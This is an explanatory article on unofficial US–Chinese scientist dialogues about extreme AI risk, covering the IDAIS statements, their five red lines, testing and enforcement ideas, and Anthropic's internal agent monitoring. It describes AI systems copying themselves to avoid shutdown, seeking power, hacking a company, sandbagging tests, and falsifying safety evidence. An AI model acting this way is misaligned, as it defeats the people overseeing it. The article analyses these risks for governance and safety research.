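# Track 2 dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists on extreme AI risk

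## Unofficial diplomacy and the risks the scientists discuss

Since 2019, scientists and policy experts from China and Western countries have met outside official channels to discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control or help someone cause mass harm. These meetings, which diplomats call Track 2 dialogues, have focused more on catastrophe since October 2023. The best known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by a non-profit called the Safe AI Forum. IDAIS participants issued joint statements after meetings at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Universities and think tanks also hold quieter exchanges. Participants in these meetings cannot sign agreements on behalf of governments. The American and Chinese governments left their official AI dialogue idle from May 2024 to May 2026.

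### The three tracks

Track 1 is official diplomacy between people who negotiate for their states. Track 2 consists of unofficial talks between scientists, scholars, former officials or company staff, who cannot bind their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials also take part, usually in a personal capacity.

Practitioners use the term Track 1.5 loosely. Burgess and Burgess (2010), in *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, a handbook for the United States Institute of Peace, note that it can also refer to officials borrowing unofficial methods or authorising private people to act as go-betweens. Jane Cai of the *South China Morning Post* reported on a "Track 1.5 dialogue" between the Asia Society, a New York think tank, and the International Liaison Department, the Chinese Communist Party's diplomatic arm. A meeting's attendance list is therefore a better guide to how official it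 was than its label.

Unofficial talks are useful for tasks that officials find awkward. A professor can suggest a limit on her country's weapons to start a discussion, whereas the other side may treat the same suggestion from a diplomat as an offer and hold her to it. Non-officials can also settle what terms mean before a government has to accept or reject them. One such term is "red line", meaning a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have, whoever builds it. Settling terms matters in AI because states do not agree on what "safety" covers or how to measure it. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes this disagreement central to its case for scientists' meetings. Repeated meetings also help people on each side learn whom to call and whom they can trust. The NCAFP, an American body that has run talks on the Taiwan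 Strait since the mid-1990s, values long-running dialogues because new ideas need time to gain acceptance.

Sometimes unofficial talks are the only ones available. According to Pacific Forum (2024), the United States began sponsoring Track 1.5 talks with China on nuclear weapons in 2004 because it knew little about the two countries' nuclear relationship and their officials were not discussing it.

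The participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. In a 2022 case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani describes how a new idea from such a meeting becomes policy. The participants think of it at the meeting, then pass it to decision makers at home, who adopt it. Governments can also obstruct the talks, which Burgess and Burgess warn "will lead nowhere" if a state refuses passports to its citizens or visas to its visitors.

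### Misuse and loss of control

Extreme AI risk means mass-scale harm from advanced AI, and it has two parts.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a model could give expert guidance to someone who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the training to make a pathogen more dangerous. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) name help with dangerous pathogens among the catastrophic risks and report that Chinese institutions already test whether models would advise users on making dangerous chemicals.

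Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, operators might decide to switch off a system in the middle of a long task. Because stopping would make the task fail, the system has already copied itself to computers they do not run, and they cannot find every copy. This could happen even if nobody intends harm and the system has no malice. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who takes part in IDAIS, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that a system whose goal includes or implies its own continued operation has, in effect, a survival objective, and that a badly specified goal in a powerful enough system could then have severe results.

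The likelihood of these risks remains disputed. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive but growing. They cited reports from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI of AI systems that deceived people, pretended to agree with human values or got around oversight.

Concern about both misuse of AI and loss of control over it exists in both countries. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and senior experts. Four US senators warned that advanced AI could one day help develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models able to deceive humans or to replicate or modify themselves. Both governments also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions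 intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that they looked for statements recognising extreme risks, so the collection shows that some senior figures hold such views but not how common those views are.

They also found a difference that complicates conversations about "AI safety". The same Chinese standards count text that violates "core Socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power, among the main security risks. A Chinese regulator and a Western scientist may both ask for safer models, but the regulator may also mean models that users cannot turn against the party.

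### Why the United States and China, and why their governments struggle

The companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI systems are concentrated in the United States and China. In 2024, Wasil and Durgin judged most Chinese models to be well behind American ones. A year later, however, Singer and colleagues wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, confirmed that China's most advanced AI was competitive worldwide. A limit that binds developers in only one of the two countries leaves those in the other free to cross it, and an engineered epidemic or a runaway AI system would cross borders.

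Official contact has nonetheless been limited. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, AI first reached the agenda of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Academic contact is much more extensive. American and Chinese researchers write papers together more often than researchers from any other pair of countries, and China has been the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017, although most American work in that field has no foreign co-author.

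Trade restrictions, military interest and secrecy make the subject hard for governments. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, explicitly to preserve an American lead in AI, so a Chinese official who hears an American proposal to limit powerful systems has reason to wonder whether it is another way to keep China behind. Armed forces as well as safety researchers are interested in models that can find weaknesses in computer networks or advise on pathogens. Testing a model for such abilities requires information about weapons that states keep secret, and Bucknall and colleagues count leaks of that information among the main risks of working together.

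They also fear that sharing safety research may help a rival, because such research can make a model more capable. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training and that also improved performance. Another fear is that software written jointly by two rivals could contain a hidden backdoor. They conclude that some subjects are safer to share than others, and they favour work on common protocols and on verification, meaning ways for one party to check another's safety claims without relying on its word. They are not neutral observers, since two of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Bengio is another co-author. But their argument does not depend on optimism about either government, and it explains why the scientists' meetings return so often to testing and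 checking.

### The Pugwash model

The organisers and hosts of IDAIS look back to the Cold War, and above all to the Pugwash conferences. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other prominent figures published a manifesto warning that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt, and urging scientists to meet and discuss it. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, 2018). They came as individuals, not as government delegates. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton hosted the meeting on his estate and paid for it. A small standing committee organised further conferences, and national groups formed in more than twenty countries over the next decade. The movement later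 dropped Eaton as a sponsor because Americans had come to see him as pro-Soviet. In 1995 the Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize jointly to the conferences and to Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had run them for years.

Admirers credit Pugwash with helping to bring about several arms control treaties. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, lists the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and presents IDAIS as a similar effort. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Pugwash Conferences* give shorter lists. These are also sympathetic sources, since British Pugwash belongs to the movement and the Academy housed its American committee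 for many years. The Nobel Prize website's page, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, says members "played a key role behind the scenes" in drafting the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties, but says only that "many" link Pugwash to the ABM Treaty and the chemical weapons convention.

Historians have found Pugwash's influence hard to check. Kraft and colleagues note that many relevant papers are still classified, and that a deliberately informal channel leaves few traces of its influence. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, thought there was a "fairly strong case" in the literature for Pugwash's influence, particularly on the 1963 and 1972 treaties, where people close to the negotiations had credited it directly. He added that he had read a summary of the literature but no detailed case study.

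Rani's study of the ABM Treaty examines whether scientists helped bring it about, drawing mostly on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. American scientists had concluded that missile defences were dangerous. The cheapest response to a missile shield is to build more warheads, which speeds up the arms race. In a crisis, a shield also favours whoever strikes first, because it then has to stop only a weakened second strike. The Americans made this argument to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of that year. The evidence for these exchanges is good, but there is little direct evidence of what the Soviet scientists told their leaders. The leaders may also have already decided that missile defence would never work, in which case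 they gave up nothing by limiting it and didn't need scientists to persuade them. Rani considers this explanation about as likely as Evangelista's, in which the scientists' argument was crucial. Even if Pugwash did influence the treaty, it is the most famous success of its kind, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary unofficial dialogue achieves.

The Pugwash conferences are also an imperfect precedent for the AI dialogues. They mattered largely because Soviet and American scientists had almost no other place to talk about nuclear policy in 1957. Chinese and American AI researchers already write papers together, but they lack a regular occasion to discuss limits on the technology with people who have access to their governments. That gap is smaller, though perhaps more important to fill.

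### What "unofficial" means in China

The Soviet government tried, with mixed success, to direct its Pugwash delegates. The delegates also had connections to the leadership that few Western scientists could match, and the last step in Evangelista's account depends on those connections. Chinese participants in AI talks are in a similar position on both counts.

Most Chinese research institutions belong to the state to some degree. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a May 2024 study by the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, sorts the country's more than 1,900 think tanks into three kinds. "Official" think tanks sit inside party or government bodies, under party secretaries who hold bureaucratic rank. "Semi-official" ones belong to public organisations such as universities and have more freedom to choose their work. For example, the Chongyang Institute at Renmin University is largely privately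 funded, but the university's party committee can veto its activities and open disciplinary proceedings. "Civil" think tanks have no public parent, but they must register with a ministry and keep an approved sponsor that reviews their foreign exchanges, among other things. They can lose their registration if they lose their sponsor.

Important AI institutions fall across this range. Tsinghua University is public. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as state-backed research laboratories, and the Beijing academy's head has also held a chair at Peking University. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a research and services body, sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The arrangement can be deliberately vague, as Singer and colleagues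 show in their account of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of such institutions that launched in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear.

According to Singer and colleagues, academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China and often advise senior leaders. Leaders can respond to a report with a *pishi*, a written comment that may signal approval or request further research. American professors with ideas about AI have no equivalent and must compete for attention with lobbyists, companies and Congress.

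Chinese think tanks also take instructions from the state. A 2015 directive called for think tanks that would serve the party and government and, in the words of CSEP, an Indian think tank, "strengthen China's voice abroad". MERICS found that what Chinese think tanks tell foreigners must match the official line, including in Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings, and that Chinese scholars complain about this. Contributors to a Hoover Institution volume of about 2019 reported that Chinese universities and think tanks needed central government approval to host a dialogue, including vetting of topics and foreign guests. MERICS studied policy institutes, so it is less certain how far the same constraints apply to computer scientists discussing how to test a model.

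A Chinese scientist's signature on a joint statement therefore probably means that nobody with the power to object did so, though it does not amount to the Chinese state's consent. An American scientist's signature does not indicate whether Washington objects. Western unofficial talks are not always independent of government either. The American government sponsored the 2004 nuclear dialogue, for example, though Pacific Forum billed it as unofficial.

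## The first two meetings: Ditchley Park in 2023 and Beijing in 2024

The first IDAIS statement with both Chinese and Western signatures came from an October 2023 meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four people convened it. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded and heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. FAR.AI organised the event with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2023), the conveners wanted a shared understanding of the risks that could inform talks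 between governments, and a basis for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

They timed the statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. CHAI published it on 31 October, and the next day a Chinese vice minister of science and technology spoke at the summit's opening session. The first IDAIS meeting is easy to confuse with the summit, and Gardels places it at Bletchley Park. CHAI's release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places it at Ditchley Park "earlier this month". IDAIS's website dates the meeting to 31 October, but that is the date of the release. The confusion over the location may come from press coverage. *The actual statement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an article that introduced the signatories as Chinese academics attending the Bletchley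 summit.

### What the Ditchley signatories asked for

The nineteen signatories wrote that users could already get round the safety filters on the most capable models, that these models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They added that even systems that do what their makers intend could destabilise existing institutions. They write in the English text that they believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese text has "will" instead of "may".

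Most of their demands would give governments more information about AI. They wanted compulsory registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They did not say what that level should be, or how a government would find everyone who had downloaded and altered an open model. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents.

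Developers of the most capable models would have to let independent auditors check both the safety of the model and the company's information security. They would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their policies for managing risk and their predictions of how a model would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are useful because regulators can use them to judge how well the developer understands its model, as well as the model itself. If a company predicts that its model will refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, and an auditor quickly gets the explanation, the regulator learns that the company misjudged how its model would behave.

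The statement also called for "clear red lines". If a system crossed one, it and all its copies would have to be shut down immediately, and governments would cooperate to keep the ability to do this. This helps explain the demand to register copies, since nobody can shut down a copy they don't know about. Before release, and during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross the lines. In the Chinese version, developers must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds closer to a licence. Neither version lists the red lines.

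The signatories asked only for a "coordination process" at the international level. The press article quoted in *The actual statement* described this as a call for an international regulatory body, which goes further than the text.

The signatories' call for safety funding drew the most comment. They asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The figure also appeared that autumn in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article whose 24 authors included Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, called the proposal powerful in its newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #4* and expected the standing of the Chinese conveners to help it in China. The signatories did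 not explain why they chose a third or define safety spending. A company could reach the target without changing much by counting reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models both safer and more saleable.

Concordia AI also compared the other demands with existing Chinese rules. China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, but these did not focus on the risks that worried the scientists. For example, under a draft standard of October 2023, reviewers would check 4,000 items from a model's training data and the model's answers to 1,000 test questions. At least 96% of the items and 90% of the answers would have to pass. Reviewers would look for content that violated "socialist core values", discrimination, and breaches of commercial rules or people's rights. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for offensive answers, but it would be too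 low for requests for instructions on making nerve agents.

### Two days in Beijing

The group met again on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner from the University of Toronto, and specialists in AI governance joined the three conveners who had won the same award or held a chair at Berkeley.

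On the first day the participants presented their research agendas in AI safety, discussed possible forms of regulation, and then agreed on a list of red lines, according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI. They discussed existential risk and the need for countries to cooperate, and the organisers report that "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

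This account comes from the hosts, who had reason to report a warm reception, and it does not name or quote the officials. The other evidence that the officials attended is stronger than the evidence that they were enthusiastic. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* also reported that Chinese officials took part and described this as "tacit official endorsement". Two weeks later, the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley warned in a speech at a major Beijing forum that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* found no new official position in the speech.

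Two Chinese signatories presented the idea to Chinese audiences that month. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises on policy, told a Chinese magazine that countries should agree on bottom lines for AI, much as they have common rules for civil aviation safety. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing academy, called at the same forum for keeping AI from crossing certain red lines. Unofficial meetings are meant to spread ideas in roughly this way, though these statements show only the first step.

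The scientists seem to have agreed easily among themselves. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended and signed, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" about the red lines. The wording may have helped, because several of the lines depend on an adjective or adverb that readers can interpret differently.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes each red line in a sentence or two. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it. They set no thresholds and named no tests, so the tests below are possible ways to check each line.

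**Autonomous replication or improvement.** Under this line, a system must not "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. They included both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so the rule also covers a model that trains its own successor.

The phrase "be able to" makes this a limit on what a system can do, even if it never does it. Whether a developer has complied therefore depends on what counts as the system. Suppose a model has the skill to install itself on a new server, but its developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) where the model cannot reach them. If the system includes these security measures, it cannot copy itself and the developer has complied. If the system is only the model, the developer has already crossed the line and has to remove the skill or withdraw the model. The signatories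 also required both approval and assistance but did not say how much of either. A manager who types "go ahead" has approved, but it is much less clear that she has assisted.

Self-replication is fairly easy to test. Testers can put a model on an isolated computer that holds its weights, give it access to a second computer and see whether it starts a working copy there without their help. Self-improvement is harder to test. Testers could give the model the code and data behind a smaller model and see whether it produces a better one unaided, but success would not prove that it could improve a system as large as itself.

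**Power seeking.** No AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This time the signatories restricted what a system does, so a system that could take control of a network but never tries would comply. The organisers' report obscures this by describing the lines as a ban on developing systems that *can* seek power.

The meaning of "unduly" matters because a useful system often has to gain some power. An AI agent that processes invoices may need access to the payment system, and one that manages an investment fund well will control more money each year. "Unduly" could mean "beyond what the operator authorised", but then an agent whose owner tells it to gain control of a country's newspapers would not be gaining power unduly. Society could set the standard instead, but China and the United States would probably set different ones.

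A test works best when the testers have decided in advance what the agent needs. They can give it a task that requires one folder, leave an administrator's password in view and see whether it logs in as the administrator. This kind of test would not detect slow gains in influence, such as a ministry coming to rely on an AI assistant for every decision, because no single action is out of place.

**Assisting weapon development.** An AI system must not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and it must not violate the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. The second requirement could mean that a system must not help people break the conventions, or that it must not break them itself, though only states are parties to them.

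Whether a model substantially increases ability depends on whose ability is meant and what the model is compared with. A chatbot that summarises textbooks may help a school-leaver a good deal but be no help to a government weapons laboratory. It may also add little to what the school-leaver could find with a search engine. The signatories mentioned only "design", but for many weapons the harder part is making or spreading the agent, and a literal reading might not cover a model that helped only with production.

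The natural test is to randomly assign untrained volunteers to two groups, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and set both a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. If 10% of the internet group and 30% of the model group succeed, the model has tripled the success rate. Someone still has to decide whether that is substantial, which presumably depends on how many people might try the dangerous task and how many could die.

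**Cyberattacks.** This line again limits ability, covering any system able to "autonomously" carry out a cyberattack that causes "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories did not say whether an attack is autonomous if a person picks the target and the system does the rest. They also gave no sum for "serious", though a loss of $1 million could close a small clinic and would barely affect a large bank. "Equivalent harm" presumably covers things like a hospital losing its records, but somebody would have to decide how to compare such harm with a financial loss.

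Testers can build a copy of a company's network, tell an agent to break in and see how far it gets without help. This measures skill at intrusion well, but testers can only estimate the financial loss. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. The break-in shows that the models could attack a real company. Whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on how much the damage cost, or how much the same skill could have cost elsewhere, and the Beijing statement doesn't specify how large a loss would count.

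The last red line, on deception, forbids a system that can consistently give its designers or regulators a wrong impression of how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four. A chatbot that lies to customers about a refund does not cross this line, because customers are neither designers nor regulators and refunds have nothing to do with the other four. A system that fooled its designers once might not cross it either, since the signatories wrote "consistently". But they did not require any intention to deceive, and a model that does badly on a test because the question confused it also leaves its designers with a false idea of what it can do.

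A system that crosses this line can make the tests for the other lines unreliable. If a model can recognise a test of its hacking skills and deliberately fail, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks them. Testers therefore have to test their own methods. One team could train several models, teach some of them to hide a skill, and ask a second team to identify those models. If the second team finds only half of the hidden skills, its report that a real model hides nothing deserves little confidence. IDAIS devoted its Shanghai meeting of July 2025 to evidence of deception in existing systems.

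The signatories wanted researchers to turn the lines into usable tests before there was "a meaningful risk of them being crossed". That work has been slow, and people have proposed new subjects for red lines faster than they have defined the existing ones. In April 2025 a group that included two signatories of the Beijing statement wrote that the criteria for meaningful human approval were still unclear. That September, Nobel laureates and AI developers called for international red lines without saying what the lines should be, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports, although many of them had also signed the Beijing list. Participants in an expert meeting in Athens in 2025 discussed seven areas for red lines, including children's safety, lethal autonomous weapons and human rights, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable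 AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) presents its specific lines as ideas with notable support and not as a full consensus.

### How the lines would be enforced

The Beijing statement ends with proposals on governance, on testing and on scientific cooperation.

Under the governance proposals, each country would immediately require registration of models and training runs above thresholds of "compute or capability". Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The Ditchley signatories had mentioned only capability, which nobody can measure until a model exists. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, so a compute threshold lets a government learn about a training run in advance. Such a threshold misses models that become dangerous through better methods rather than more compute.

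Regulators in each country would then adopt similar requirements, and international auditors would check each country. Countries that failed would lose access to global markets for their AI. For example, if one government let its developers release models without testing whether they could help people make pathogens, other countries would stop buying those models until it changed its rules. The statement also called for multilateral institutions to prevent the most dangerous technologies from spreading while sharing the benefits of AI widely.

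Losing foreign customers would hurt a company that depends on exports more than it would hurt the United States or China, which both have large domestic markets and already restrict some of their technology trade with each other. It would not affect a system that a developer or an army uses only in-house. Government testing had the same gap. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, noted that the American and British AI safety institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the ones that companies used internally. Ghaffary reported that in September 2026 Anthropic repeated its plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees, but this would help with only one company, on terms that the company chooses.

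The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. They suggested experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Experiments are the easiest to carry out, but they can only put an upper limit on a risk. If a model makes no attempt to copy itself in 10,000 independent trials, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If customers run that model a million times a day, the developer cannot rule out 300 attempts a day. Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test. A proof would avoid the problem, but proving that a system will never act "unduly" requires a mathematical definition of the word. In Venice in September 2024, the group developed the burden of proof into a more detailed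 scheme.

The proposals for cooperation were the most modest. The signatories wanted visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops, and again called for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Some of them evidently found this figure high. That same month Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed both statements, argued in public for at least 10 or 15%, comparing AI with the nuclear power equipment industry, which he said devotes 95% of its research and development spending to safety. Concordia AI noted that Ya-Qin Zhang's proposal also fell short of a third. Several people from Chinese companies, among them Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, but it did not commit their firms to any particular measure.

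A later figure from Anthropic suggests that a leading developer may be far from the target. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic called this estimate conservative because some safety research relies more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The scientists' target was also a share of the budget, which includes salaries, but staff spending would have to favour safety very heavily to raise the share from 6% to 33%.

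### Does a model that leads a quarter of the research cross the line?

The ban on self-improvement is the one that developers are now getting closer to breaking in their everyday work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by a new measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

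The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating under close direction on about two thirds of it. Anthropic said it had not reached AL5 in any area it measured. At that level, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

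Read literally, the Beijing statement does not forbid this. It rules out a system that can improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". For the 26%, people gave the instruction, which is explicit approval, and supervised, which is at least some assistance. For the rest, people did more. The ban begins at AL5, a level Anthropic says Claude has not reached.

The ban concerns what a system can do, while the index records how Anthropic's staff actually use Claude. Claude might be able to finish some projects alone if they let it, but the published figures do not show this, and finding out would take an experiment. There are also reasons to treat 26% as a rough number. Anthropic calculated it from internal records, including Slack messages, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

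The people who wrote the ban could still worry, because the same literal reading would allow much more. If Claude led all of Anthropic's research next year, with a person writing each instruction and supervising each project, the company would still comply with the ban. The wording does not distinguish between a researcher who understands a change to the next model and one who accepts it because the results look good.

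The scale of the work makes the second kind of approval more likely. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. At one second per decision, approving them all would take about 1,100 people working eight hours every day of the month. Instead, an online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 that month, or some 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews what the agents have done and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. So a machine has approved nearly every step of a project that a human approved. The statement does not specify whether the project or each step needs "explicit human approval", so both sides of an argument could cite it in their favor.

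Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Fudan and Tsinghua universities, tried to define more exactly where the danger begins. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. By their definition, agents "automate most internal research and engineering" when a laboratory would lose more output by giving up its agents than by dismissing half of its researchers and software engineers. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 such people might have an output of 100, which would fall to 60 without agents and to 70 with agents but only 500 people. That laboratory has passed the point, even though a human may still supervise every task. Anthropic's index doesn't show whether the company has passed it, because the index measures the share of work led by AI, not the output that would be lost without it.

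Clymer and colleagues also describe a later and more serious point, which resembles the danger behind the Beijing ban. At that point, agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for instance within a year, with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. They would need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers then use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues call the routes to this point speculative and think it may never be reached. They describe both points as non-binding aids to communication.

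Their worries about the earlier point apply to a laboratory in which a human supervises everything. An agent with its own goals could corrupt training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, fail to report bad behaviour in another model, or run unauthorised research on the company's computers. Each of these would make human approval less meaningful, since the person approving the next model would be relying on evidence that the agent had altered. Nothing in Anthropic's figures indicates that this has happened there, and the low number of blocked actions is mildly reassuring, provided that the monitor catches what it should.

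Clymer and colleagues say little about who gives permission and more about what people know. They recommend that developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, and not let AI judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Developers should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and protect their most important software from theft by people or by the AI itself. Anthropic's monitors address the misuse of computing power, but neither they nor the 26% figure measures how well the staff who approve a new Claude understand the work that the previous one did on it.

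## September 2024: the Venice statement

The Beijing signatories had listed things AI systems must never do and suggested how governments might enforce those limits, but six months later no one was responsible for enforcing them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who signed all of the first three IDAIS statements, described the problem in a New York Times report, reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*. She asked "who are you going to call?" if researchers found that models were starting to improve themselves.

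The third IDAIS meeting took up that question at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice, which belongs to the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen. His Berggruen Institute hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum. The release from FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives the dates as 6 to 8 September 2024, while the dialogues' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and the Times give 5 to 8 September. The release and the web page both describe a three-day event, so some participants may have arrived on the 5th.

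On the first day the scientists held sessions on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, which became the basis of a joint statement. On the second day policymakers and other experts joined them, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The scientists presented the statement, and the group discussed how governments could act on it. Robinson also signed the statement.

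### Safety as a public good

The signatories titled their text *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The group's Ditchley statement (IDAIS, 2023) had already used the phrase "global public good", but in Venice it became the main argument for cooperation.

In economics, a public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish are not a public good because each catch leaves fewer for others, and a satellite network is not one because its owner can lock people out. Protection from a runaway AI system resembles a stable climate. If every developer kept its systems under control, people in Peru would be as safe from them as people in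 California, whether or not Peru had paid for any of the research.

That is also why each state has a reason to spend too little. Suppose five countries face the same risk, and a $10 billion research programme would spare each of them $6 billion in expected damage, or $30 billion in total. A country that paid for the programme alone would lose $4 billion, and each country would do best if the other four paid. If they all wait for one another, nobody funds the research. If they split the bill, each would pay $2 billion and end up $4 billion better off, but they would need an agreement and a way to know that the others had paid.

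Companies face the same temptation, because a developer pays for its own safety work while most of the benefit goes to others. For this reason, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international safety research project, noting that AI safety "may be underfunded by default".

The arithmetic changes if one country has much more at stake. A country that expected to save $12 billion would pay for the whole programme itself, and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes be in this position with AI safety, but warn that powers acting separately could also push each other to race faster.

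The analogy with clean air or a stable climate is weaker for safety techniques than for safety itself. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good, but a company can keep a technique secret, and it may want to, because the technique can also make AI more capable. For example, a method that makes an AI agent follow long, complicated instructions faithfully would make the agent less likely to do something its operators never wanted, but also better at running a rival army's supplies. If sharing such a method saved a country $6 billion in expected damage but lost it an advantage it valued at $7 billion, the country would refuse to share, even if someone else had paid for the research.

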